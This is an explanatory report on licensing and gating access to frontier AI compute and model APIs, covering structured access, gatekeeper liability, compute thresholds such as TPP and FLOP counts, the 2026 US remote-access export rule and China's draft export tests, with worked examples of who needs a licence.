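# Licensing and gating access to frontier AI compute and model APIs: eligibility, enforcement and graduated sanctions

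## What is being gated, and who can hold the gate

Access control for frontier AI means that a company or government decides who may use the strongest AI models or the computing power behind them, and on what terms. Frontier compute usually means clusters of advanced AI chips large enough to train or serve models near the current best. A model API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers. A gate is any point in the supply chain where someone can grant, limit or refuse access. The gatekeeper who operates it may be a chip seller, data centre operator, cloud provider, model developer or government. Some gates are based on law, and others only on a company's terms of service.

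### Training and running, owning and renting

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to compute an output from a new input is called inference. A training run takes far more computing than a single answer, but a popular model gives so many answers that inference occupies most of the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects company estimates from around 2021: Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload, Nvidia at 80 to 90%, and Google at 60% of the energy it spent on machine learning. The paper also estimates that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips. So a party that cannot assemble the thousands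 of chips needed for training may still find enough to run a frontier model, if it can get the weights.

Most developers rent AI chips because owning them is expensive. A large data centre costs up to several billion dollars, and one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Amazon had announced by early 2024 would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Under the rental arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer chooses which programs to run, sends them to the provider's machines over a network and pays for the time used, but never takes possession of the hardware. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this market when Sastry and colleagues described it in 2024.

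Holding a model's weights differs in a similar way from using its API. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it, run the model on any suitable hardware and retrain it, including to remove its safety features. An API user has only an account, which Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, likens to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. API gates don't apply to open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published.

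Shevlane gives DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft, as an example of a failed compromise. Its researchers worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model but held back the last piece of code, which turns the model's calculations into text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, so withholding the code could not separate good uses from bad ones.

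### Excludability

Economists call a good excludable when its holder can keep other people from using it, and rivalrous when one person's use leaves less for others. AI chips are both. Whoever possesses a chip controls the network connection that carries instructions to it, and can close that connection if they notice a hacker using the chip. Published data and algorithms are neither, because copying costs almost nothing and removing the original leaves the copies in circulation. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

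Model weights are excludable while they are kept on a well-guarded server, but not after they are published or stolen. A developer that sells access through an API earns money from the weights while keeping the power to exclude users.

### From the chip seller to the API user

Suppose a chip seller ships several thousand AI chips to a data centre operator, a cloud provider rents them to a model developer, and the developer sells API access to a software company.

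A chip seller can refuse an order, but it knows the buyer and the declared destination and very little about what happens after the sale. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) compared control over shipped chips with control over rented ones. They found that for shipped chips, control over who uses them ends at the first sale, and nobody can control how they are used or halt that use later. The new owner decides who else can use the chips. Heim and Egan add that authorities who discover a forbidden resale can still punish the people responsible, for instance with sanctions, and that chipmakers might one day build restrictions into the hardware, which was a research topic at the time.

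The data centre operator houses the machines and can cut their power or network connection. It is often also the cloud provider. Where the two are separate firms, the operator may know little about the cloud provider's customers.

The cloud provider can see much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reports that providers already collect billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. It argues that a provider could probably use these to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and calculate how much compute each has consumed. The provider would have to inspect the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the training or whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The provider can also stop the service at any moment, but that only prevents future use, and a developer that has finished training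 and downloaded its weights keeps them.

The model developer is subject to gating as the cloud provider's customer and acts as gatekeeper to its own users. It can observe those users more closely than anyone else in the chain because every request and answer passes through its system. Shevlane describes how the developer can therefore set rules on what users may ask, monitor what they do, shut out those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Revoking an API key takes effect at once, but the developer cannot recall answers the user has already saved. The developer also sees less when its customer is a software company that builds the model into its own product, because the people who type the requests have accounts with that company and the developer may not know who they are. OpenAI addressed this in its early API by requiring approval for each application.

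An AI developer and its compute provider can be the same company. Google, for example, designs models and trains them in its own data centres. According to Sastry and colleagues, most major developers of large models in 2024 either belonged to one of the three big cloud companies or had a compute partnership with one. Such a provider has to police its own subsidiary or a partner whose success benefits it, and a firm that uses its own chips has no outside provider at all. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover these cases too, so that a company cannot escape the rules by calling its training run internal.

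### Licence and contract

A licence is permission that the law requires before someone may act. Chip exports are the plainest case. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it revised the controls a year later. A seller that ships a controlled chip without the required licence breaks the law, whatever its contract with the buyer provides. (In software the word has another meaning: the "licence" attached to a downloadable model states the owner's terms of use, and no public authority need have approved anything.)

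When access is governed by contract, a customer needs only the provider's consent. OpenAI released its GPT-3 language models this way in 2020. It approved users, limited what they could do and held application builders to safety standards, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about uses such as mass disinformation. A company can change terms like these whenever it likes, and far faster than a legislature could. But a customer turned away by one provider can apply to another, whereas a licensing law covers every seller within its scope.

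Regulators can also work through contracts. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of private firms as public enforcers, describes rules under which a firm must include in its contracts a right to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those it catches in violation. The customer sees what looks like an ordinary commercial term, but the law requires the firm to include it. The study describes this approach as promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design would create a large area of unaccountable authority.

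### When to make third parties police others

Lawyers have a test for when that kind of conscription makes sense. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The wider family of rules to which it belongs covers accountants and lawyers who answer for their clients' frauds, and proposals to punish employers who hire people without the right to work. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces Kraakman's four conditions, which in paraphrase are:

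1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Private parties have too little incentive, or none, to act as gatekeepers of their own accord.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

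Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as the friction that policing introduces between a gatekeeper and its honest clients.

A cloud provider does fairly well on this test when the customer is foreign. A US court can do little to a military laboratory abroad, so direct penalties will not deter it. The provider earns money by renting chips and bears little of the harm a customer's model might later do to others. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud companies then had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI compute. Detection also looks inexpensive, at least for the quantity of compute, because providers already bill by the chip-hour. The main weakness is reliability, since a customer can go to a provider in a less regulated country, buy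 its own chips, or split a large job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Providers tied to a developer also might not turn that developer away even when they could.

A model developer already has commercial reasons to keep its weights private and control its API, so it would restrict access even without a legal requirement. The argument for law therefore has to be that these restrictions would be too loose. The developer can read what users send, but a question about a virus may come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Sorting the two across a very large number of requests costs money and intrudes on the students. A user whom the developer shuts out may also find an open-weight model that is good enough. Zittrain described a close parallel in file sharing. By 2006 the newest programs connected users directly, and often no central website or service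 remained for a court to shut down.

Kraakman also distinguished between gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple check, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A chip seller can do little more than act as a bouncer. A cloud provider can also act as a whistleblower because it sees usage build up over weeks. Only the developer of an API model is in a position in the chain to act as a chaperone, the most demanding role and the most intrusive for customers.

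Later scholarship is more sceptical. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability regimes are difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify to policymakers wary of adding liability, because the advocate must show that they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than holding individuals and companies directly responsible. For AI, this objection is strongest for large domestic developers, which have known addresses and assets to lose, so a government can regulate them without going through their cloud providers. Heim and colleagues accept part of this, since they propose provider oversight as a complement to rules on developers. They reply that a government relying on developers' own reports cannot independently detect violations, and that it could do so with providers' records.

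### Where the idea came from

The practice of gating access to dangerous technology is older than frontier AI. Laboratories that make DNA to order screen those orders to prevent anyone from obtaining material for a biological weapon. In January 2022, Shevlane applied this model to AI and called it structured access. Until then, people had debated which research outputs a developer should publish and which it should withhold. Shevlane proposed asking how people should be able to use a system. He combined controls on who may use the system and for what with controls meant to stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or rebuilding it. When critics feared that this would concentrate power in technology companies, he answered that governments could regulate decisions about access, or that companies could hand those decisions to someone else.

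In 2023 the discussion moved to licences and compute. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues and, separately, Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed licensing schemes for frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues summarise the central idea as requiring a licence to obtain large amounts of AI compute, or to use it for specified purposes, so that regulators could act before a dangerous model existed. Opponents replied that licensing would keep out competitors, centralise power and encourage the largest firms to capture the regulator. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a narrower measure, know-your-customer (KYC) checks at compute providers, borrowed from banking. They preferred this to a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would reduce US providers' market share while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. US export controls at that time did not stop Chinese companies from renting,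 through the cloud, the chips they could not buy.

In 2026, a BIS rule in force since 19 November required licences for some large-scale remote access to compute, and model developers decided by contract who could use their most capable models through an API.

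## Thresholds: how much compute or capability triggers the gate

A licensing rule has to set the threshold at which a licence is required. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule of 19 November, sets it at 12,000,000 units of chip performance. The European Union's AI Act uses the number of operations used to train a model, and China's draft export rules add the model's size and its place in a ranking. Apart from model size, these triggers measure how much computing capacity a customer has at one time, how much computation went into training a model, and how well the model performs.

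### Capacity, training compute and tested capability

Capacity is a rate, which US export controls express as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is determined by the type and number of chips, so a cloud provider can calculate it when the customer signs the contract, before anyone has trained a model. But TPP doesn't account for time, so 700 chips rented for a week count the same as 700 rented for two years. It also doesn't account for whether the chips train models or run them. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a trained model needs a few dozen chips, so 750 chips could run about twenty copies.

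TPP also does not reflect how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, which often limits how quickly a large model answers. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 reads its memory about 40% faster. When BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, it used memory bandwidth as well as TPP. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, but only for chips below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

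Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, in a training run. Developers of language models estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) the model uses per token by the number of tokens in the training data, then multiplying the result by six. A token is a word or part of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

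A FLOP count tracks the scale of a model better than capacity does, but a cloud provider that hosts only part of the training cannot see the total. The count also captures little of what happens after training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews techniques such as giving a finished model tools or having it choose among several of its own answers. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, so the small model benefits from compute that may not appear in its own count.

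Thresholds based on tested capability measure most directly what worries regulators. An examiner might test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without help, and restrict it if it can. But the test needs a finished model, so it can't help decide who may rent the chips to train it. The result also depends on how hard the examiner tries, since the tools that Davidson and colleagues studied can help a model pass a test it would otherwise fail. Developers can train for a test if it is published. If officials keep it secret, as the US government does with its classified definition of a covered model, outsiders can't check how they apply it.

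### From TPP to a number of chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's analysis of the remote-access rule, gives the TPP formula in words. As an equation it is:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate steps per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because this makes two operations. Manufacturers already count both in the speeds they advertise, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, which gives the same TPP. (Nvidia's data sheets also list speeds twice as high, which assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zero. TPP ignores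 these.)

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer passes the 12,000,000 threshold with its 758th H100, or with 95 servers of eight chips each.

That is low compared with earlier US limits. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, a buyer could have received 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also set quotas for whole countries, and the law firm Perkins Coie puts the basic quota at 790,000,000 TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. At the power draw of the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues described, that would be about 8,000 chips, not counting the power used for cooling. The comparison is loose because the older limits applied to shipments or whole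 facilities, while the new threshold applies to certain customers' access.

### What 750 chips can train

Suppose a developer rents 750 H100s, just below the threshold, and trains one model on them for 90 days. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, each chip can do at most 989 trillion operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a reasonable assumption is that they reach 40% of this peak. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

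750 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In 90 days, a block of 750 H100s can perform about a quarter of the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP and one forty-third of the 10^26 in China's draft. A developer would need about 3,250 H100s to reach 10^25 in that time, and about 32,500, or some 43 blocks, to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^26 with a single block would take more than ten years.

A developer can still do a lot with 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. At that rate, 750 H100s could repeat the full training in about five months. V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of late 2024, though developers have since built much stronger ones. The threshold therefore allows serious model development while excluding training at the scale of 10^26 FLOP.

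Reaching the same TPP takes fewer chips if they are newer. The table uses the National Law Review's TPP values and repeats the calculation for two of them, assuming a peak speed of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for both.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP | FLOP from that many chips in 90 days | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
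| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 32,500 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 14,300 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 14,300 |

The B200 gives the same training total as the H100 because its TPP rises in proportion to its 16-bit speed. The B300's TPP is higher because of its faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running finished models. A developer that trains at 16 bits therefore gets about a third less training from the same TPP allowance with B300s.

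Lower precision also gives the developer more operations from the same TPP. TPP weights each operation by its bit length, but a FLOP count normally treats a 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one each. If the developer could train at 8 bits and still reach 40% of peak speed, 12,000,000 TPP would yield 4.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. At 4 bits it would yield 9.3 × 10^24, almost the AI Act's threshold. DeepSeek already did much of V3's training arithmetic at 8 bits. TPP therefore doesn't convert to training compute at a fixed rate, and anyone making the conversion has to state the precision, the utilisation and the length of the run.

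### Adding up chips across sites

The size of a data centre does not decide whether it passes the threshold. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, BIS counts the access that restricted-country companies receive, meaning companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese developer and stay below the line. (Chips bound for a much smaller facility can still need a licence under an older control, which BIS applies where such a company is the main user.)

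It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers' compute together. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s in the same building. Each has about 3.2 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. The rule's summary refers to compute supplied to "companies", and WilmerHale also uses the plural, which suggests a single total for all five. But the law firm Katten (2026) describes the trigger as access by one company, and advises operators to track compute for each customer group. An operator with many small Chinese customers would need a licence only on the first reading, so the cautious course is to add up all their compute.

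The rule is clearer for one operator with several sites. It adds together the compute these customers receive across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. A digital link between sites is enough, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) likewise describes separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. If a cloud provider gives a Chinese developer 500 H100s on each of two linked campuses, the developer's total is 1,000, which is over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted-country customers from the rest.

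Now suppose the developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. Each operator supplies about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together, the 3,500 chips can perform slightly more than 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The operators share no workloads or data, so on a plain reading their data centres are not linked and nobody needs a licence under the new control.

The developer could, however, link the sites itself by running training software that divides one job among them and regularly merges the results. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and matched the ordinary results. Doing the same with a frontier model would be much harder, but the experiment shows that the groups do not need the fast connections found inside one data centre. Sites joined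 this way arguably share a workload as one whole. It is unclear from the law firms' accounts whether links created by a customer count, or only links that the operators set up.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control covers access through an intermediary, so each operator has to count what a reseller passes on to a Chinese developer. But this count covers only the operator's own 700 chips. The exporter's duty also depends on knowledge, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. An operator that does not know about the other four leases has nothing to report to its chip supplier, and the supplier has no reason to suspect them. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main issues for industry to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

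### China's draft tests

China published its own thresholds on 16 October 2026, in draft rules that would add 23 AI-related technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. They control the opposite flow, with Beijing deciding which Chinese models and know-how may leave the country. Foreign customers could broadly go on using Chinese AI through websites and cloud platforms, while some transfers of the underlying technology, and some deployments abroad, would need government approval. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the draft would cover a model that meets any one of three tests:

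- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it places among the world's top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

A model can meet the compute test without meeting the size test, or the reverse. A model with 500 billion parameters, all active for every token, takes about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 35 trillion tokens. That meets the compute test, but the model has only a quarter of the parameters the size test requires. A model with 2 trillion parameters that activates only 50 billion for each token would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is far below the compute threshold, and whether the model meets the size test depends on whether regulators count total or active parameters. The Chinese law firm Han Kun raised this question in its analysis of the draft.

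Critics have called the ranking test vague because the draft does not identify the rankings. Many public league tables compare AI models, and a small system that excels at one specialised task might lead one of them. Liu Jing, a lawyer who took part in consultations with policymakers, told Reuters that companies wanted more clarity on how the tests would work. A ranking has the advantage that it keeps pace with the technology, because there will always be a top ten. But a developer cannot know at the start of training where its model will rank, and a rival's release may push the model out of the top ten a month after the developer applied for approval.

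The draft would also control know-how for coordinating more than 10,000 AI chips. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so this threshold is well below the cluster size needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in a single run of that length. Han Kun pointed out that one provision on chip design sets no minimum performance and might therefore cover products far from the leading edge.

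China had not adopted the tests when Reuters reported on them in late October 2026. The public could comment until 15 November, and a person familiar with the discussions expected adoption by the end of the year, with guidelines on implementation to follow. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register certain transfers, including deals that put Chinese technology under foreign ownership or control.

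### Do fixed thresholds go stale?

The main objection to any compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A threshold that covers dangerous models today would then miss equally dangerous ones in a few years. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued on such grounds that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

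How quickly this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. He gave this figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that argued for tighter chip controls.

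Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, complicate both figures. They switched off individual innovations in small models to see how much each had contributed. These innovations and others from the literature accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, against the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier work implied. Most of the difference came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, so progress for small models was much slower than people had assumed, at most about 1.5-fold a year.

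If required compute halves every eight months, the 43-fold gap between 10^26 FLOP and what 750 H100s can do in 90 days closes in about three and a half years. A developer just below the US threshold could then match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At Amodei's rate, the gap would close in less than three years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take about nine, but that rate comes from experiments far smaller than a run of 10^24 FLOP, so it is probably too slow for this case. On the two faster estimates, a threshold meant to keep a particular ability out of reach needs revision every year or two.

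A threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models becomes outdated in the opposite way, by covering too many models. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, although only a few developers had trained at that scale when EU lawmakers chose the number in 2023. Raising the threshold would exempt the weaker of these models, but it would also exempt any new model that does more with less compute. The same number therefore cannot serve both purposes for long.

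Supporters of compute thresholds reply that governments can revise them. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold through secondary legislation. BIS can move faster, since it issued the remote-access rule as an interim measure and can change the 12,000,000 figure after reading the comments. However, each reduction brings in more customers who pose no particular danger, and revisions can disrupt data centre operators, who sign contracts that run for years.

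Governments can also combine a compute threshold with other evidence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then using capability tests to decide what precautions should follow. The AI Act works roughly this way. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria, including benchmark results and the number of users.

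That answers much of the objection when the gate controls access to a finished model. A chip exporter or cloud provider applying the remote-access rule has no model to test, because the customer may not have trained it yet. For the gate on computing power, regulators can only keep the threshold up to date and count the chips correctly.

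## Who may rent frontier compute

A cloud provider can count the chips it rents out, but under the remote-access rule the number matters only for certain customers. Before the rule took effect, most companies understood US export controls to cover chip sales but not rentals.

### Why renting fell outside export controls

The EAR govern the movement of commodities, software and technology, and renting compute moves none of these to the customer. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company providing computational capacity this way was outside the EAR because it does not ship or transmit anything to the user. WilmerHale describes the opinion as widely cited guidance for cloud computing in general.

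The gap became valuable after October 2022, when BIS stopped most sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to chips going anywhere in the world "for an entity" that counts as a restricted-country company, which stopped a Chinese company from buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, as the lawyer's analysis in National Law Review points out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced US chips. The lawyer suspects that smugglers took some of those chips on to China, but questions why anyone would smuggle them when a data centre in the region could apparently serve Chinese customers lawfully.

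BIS set one limit on rentals before 2026. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned that a licence might be necessary if a supplier knew that a cloud provider would use its chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers rarely know this about an ordinary commercial tenant.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

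The US government's first plan to regulate cloud rentals directly was aimed mainly at hackers. In January 2021, President Trump signed an order against foreigners who rent American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models. On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed regulations to carry out both orders.

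The proposal would have required every US IaaS provider to run a written customer identification programme and to ensure that its foreign resellers did the same. The provider would have collected each customer's name, address, payment and contact details, and IP addresses. It would then have determined whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign, and verified the identity of those who were. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have had to certify their programmes to the Commerce Department every year, although a provider with an adequate programme for deterring abuse could have obtained an exemption.

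These checks had no minimum size, so they would have applied even to a foreign customer renting one small server. A provider that learned of a foreign customer's plan to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks would also have had to report it within 15 days. The proposal would have let the Commerce Department forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or a whole foreign jurisdiction, but it would not have required anyone to obtain a licence.

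BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in force. According to the National Law Review analysis, the new remote-access rule restricts exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States. A Chinese company can therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under that rule.

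### How the remote-access rule works

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this odd statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The main provision, a new § 744.24 of the EAR, regulates the hardware instead of the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies more than 12,000,000 TPP. This covers a chip seller in California, a server maker in Taiwan and a Malaysian operator that already has the machines. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content, but Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced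 Chips* (2026) explains that sellers of foreign-made servers containing these chips cannot use that exemption if anyone in the chain knows of the prohibited use.

As elsewhere in the EAR, a seller who is aware of a high probability of a prohibited use counts as knowing of it. BIS also expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including checks on direct and indirect ownership, and to be able to hand them over. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. BIS can also remove doubt by telling a company that it needs a licence for particular items going to particular recipients.

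**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** Because the test for customers is one of headquarters, the place where the customer signs the contract or logs in is irrelevant. China is the main concern, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries besides Macau, among them Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Zimbabwe. (The National Law Review analysis counts 22.)

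The ownership checks are broader than this test. Suppose a Chinese investor holds 30% of a company and appoints most of its board. The operator has to find out about the investor even if the company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. BIS says the wider checks are meant to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

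The control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a company from a restricted country, or provides models to it. For example, a Japanese firm that rents 2,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese carmaker can trigger the licence requirement. The rule is hardest to apply to "providing" models. A European developer might train a model on rented chips and sell access to hundreds of firms, one of them Chinese. The summaries by Katten, Legal 500 and Holland & Knight leave open whether selling API access counts as providing a model and, if it does, whether the operator must count the developer's whole cluster or only the part that serves the Chinese firm.

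**Changes of use.** A data centre might buy chips to serve local banks, then rent them to a Chinese company two years later. BIS treats that change as a new transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence for it even if it had no part in the original import. So that operators know this, anyone who ships covered hardware without a licence must tell the recipient in writing about the limit and BIS's guidance on customer checks.

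**Recommender systems.** Companies from restricted countries may use compute above the threshold without a licence if they use it only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products, services or content, such as purchases in an online shop. The system must not generate new text, images, software or other content, or incorporate a model that does. The supplier must report the customer's name, the amount of compute and the checks it performed. This exception is in the rule's text, but Katten found that it conflicts with the preamble, where BIS says that operators serving such systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence. A company planning to rely on the exception would be wise to ask BIS first.

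**Existing contracts.** A data centre that was already providing "significant" compute to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale infers that BIS means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule text Morrison Foerster quotes.

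A separate provision requires a licence to send covered hardware to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of its intended use in the data centre. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted, and it can add others. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part.

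BIS reviews applications case by case under both provisions. National Law Review lists the factors for the five countries: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. The law firms report no comparable list for the data-centre control. Case-by-case review is more favourable than the treatment of most direct sales. Katten notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse direct sales, except for some lower-performance chips going to China or Macau.

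### A Malaysian example

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. That rental exceeds the threshold by about a third. The subsidiary's Singapore address makes no difference because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It also doesn't matter that Singapore is one of the five added countries, because no chips go there.

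The operator has to question the subsidiary, and should ask who owns and controls it, where its ultimate parent is headquartered, what it will run on the chips, and whether it will resell capacity or train models for others. The operator should also count these chips together with the compute it already provides to other restricted-country customers at linked sites. Katten recommends writing the answers into the contract, along with a ban on prohibited uses and resale, and rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

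Before shipping, the chip seller must question the operator and see its checks on customers. It cannot plead ignorance if it chose not to ask. If the operator says its customers are confidential, the seller must either resolve its doubts about them or treat the sale as needing a licence.

The subsidiary does not need a licence of its own, because it never possesses or transfers the hardware. Either the seller or the operator applies for one, depending on where the chips are when the lease is arranged. The table shows the result for this lease and some variations.

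| Situation | Is a licence needed? | Who applies |
|---|---|---|
| The seller has not yet shipped the chips | Yes, under the data-centre control and because the destination is Malaysia | Chip seller |
| The chips are already in Malaysia and the lease starts after 19 November 2026 | Yes, because the use changes | Data centre operator |
| The lease was already running on 19 November 2026 | Yes, by 17 February 2027 | Data centre operator |
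| The subsidiary rents 700 H100s out of 5,000 | Not for the rental, but a new shipment to Malaysia still needs one | Chip seller, for the shipment |
| The subsidiary rents 700 H100s out of 1,200 | Yes, if BIS is right about its 2023 rule | Chip seller, for the original shipment |
| The subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Texas | Not under this rule | Nobody |

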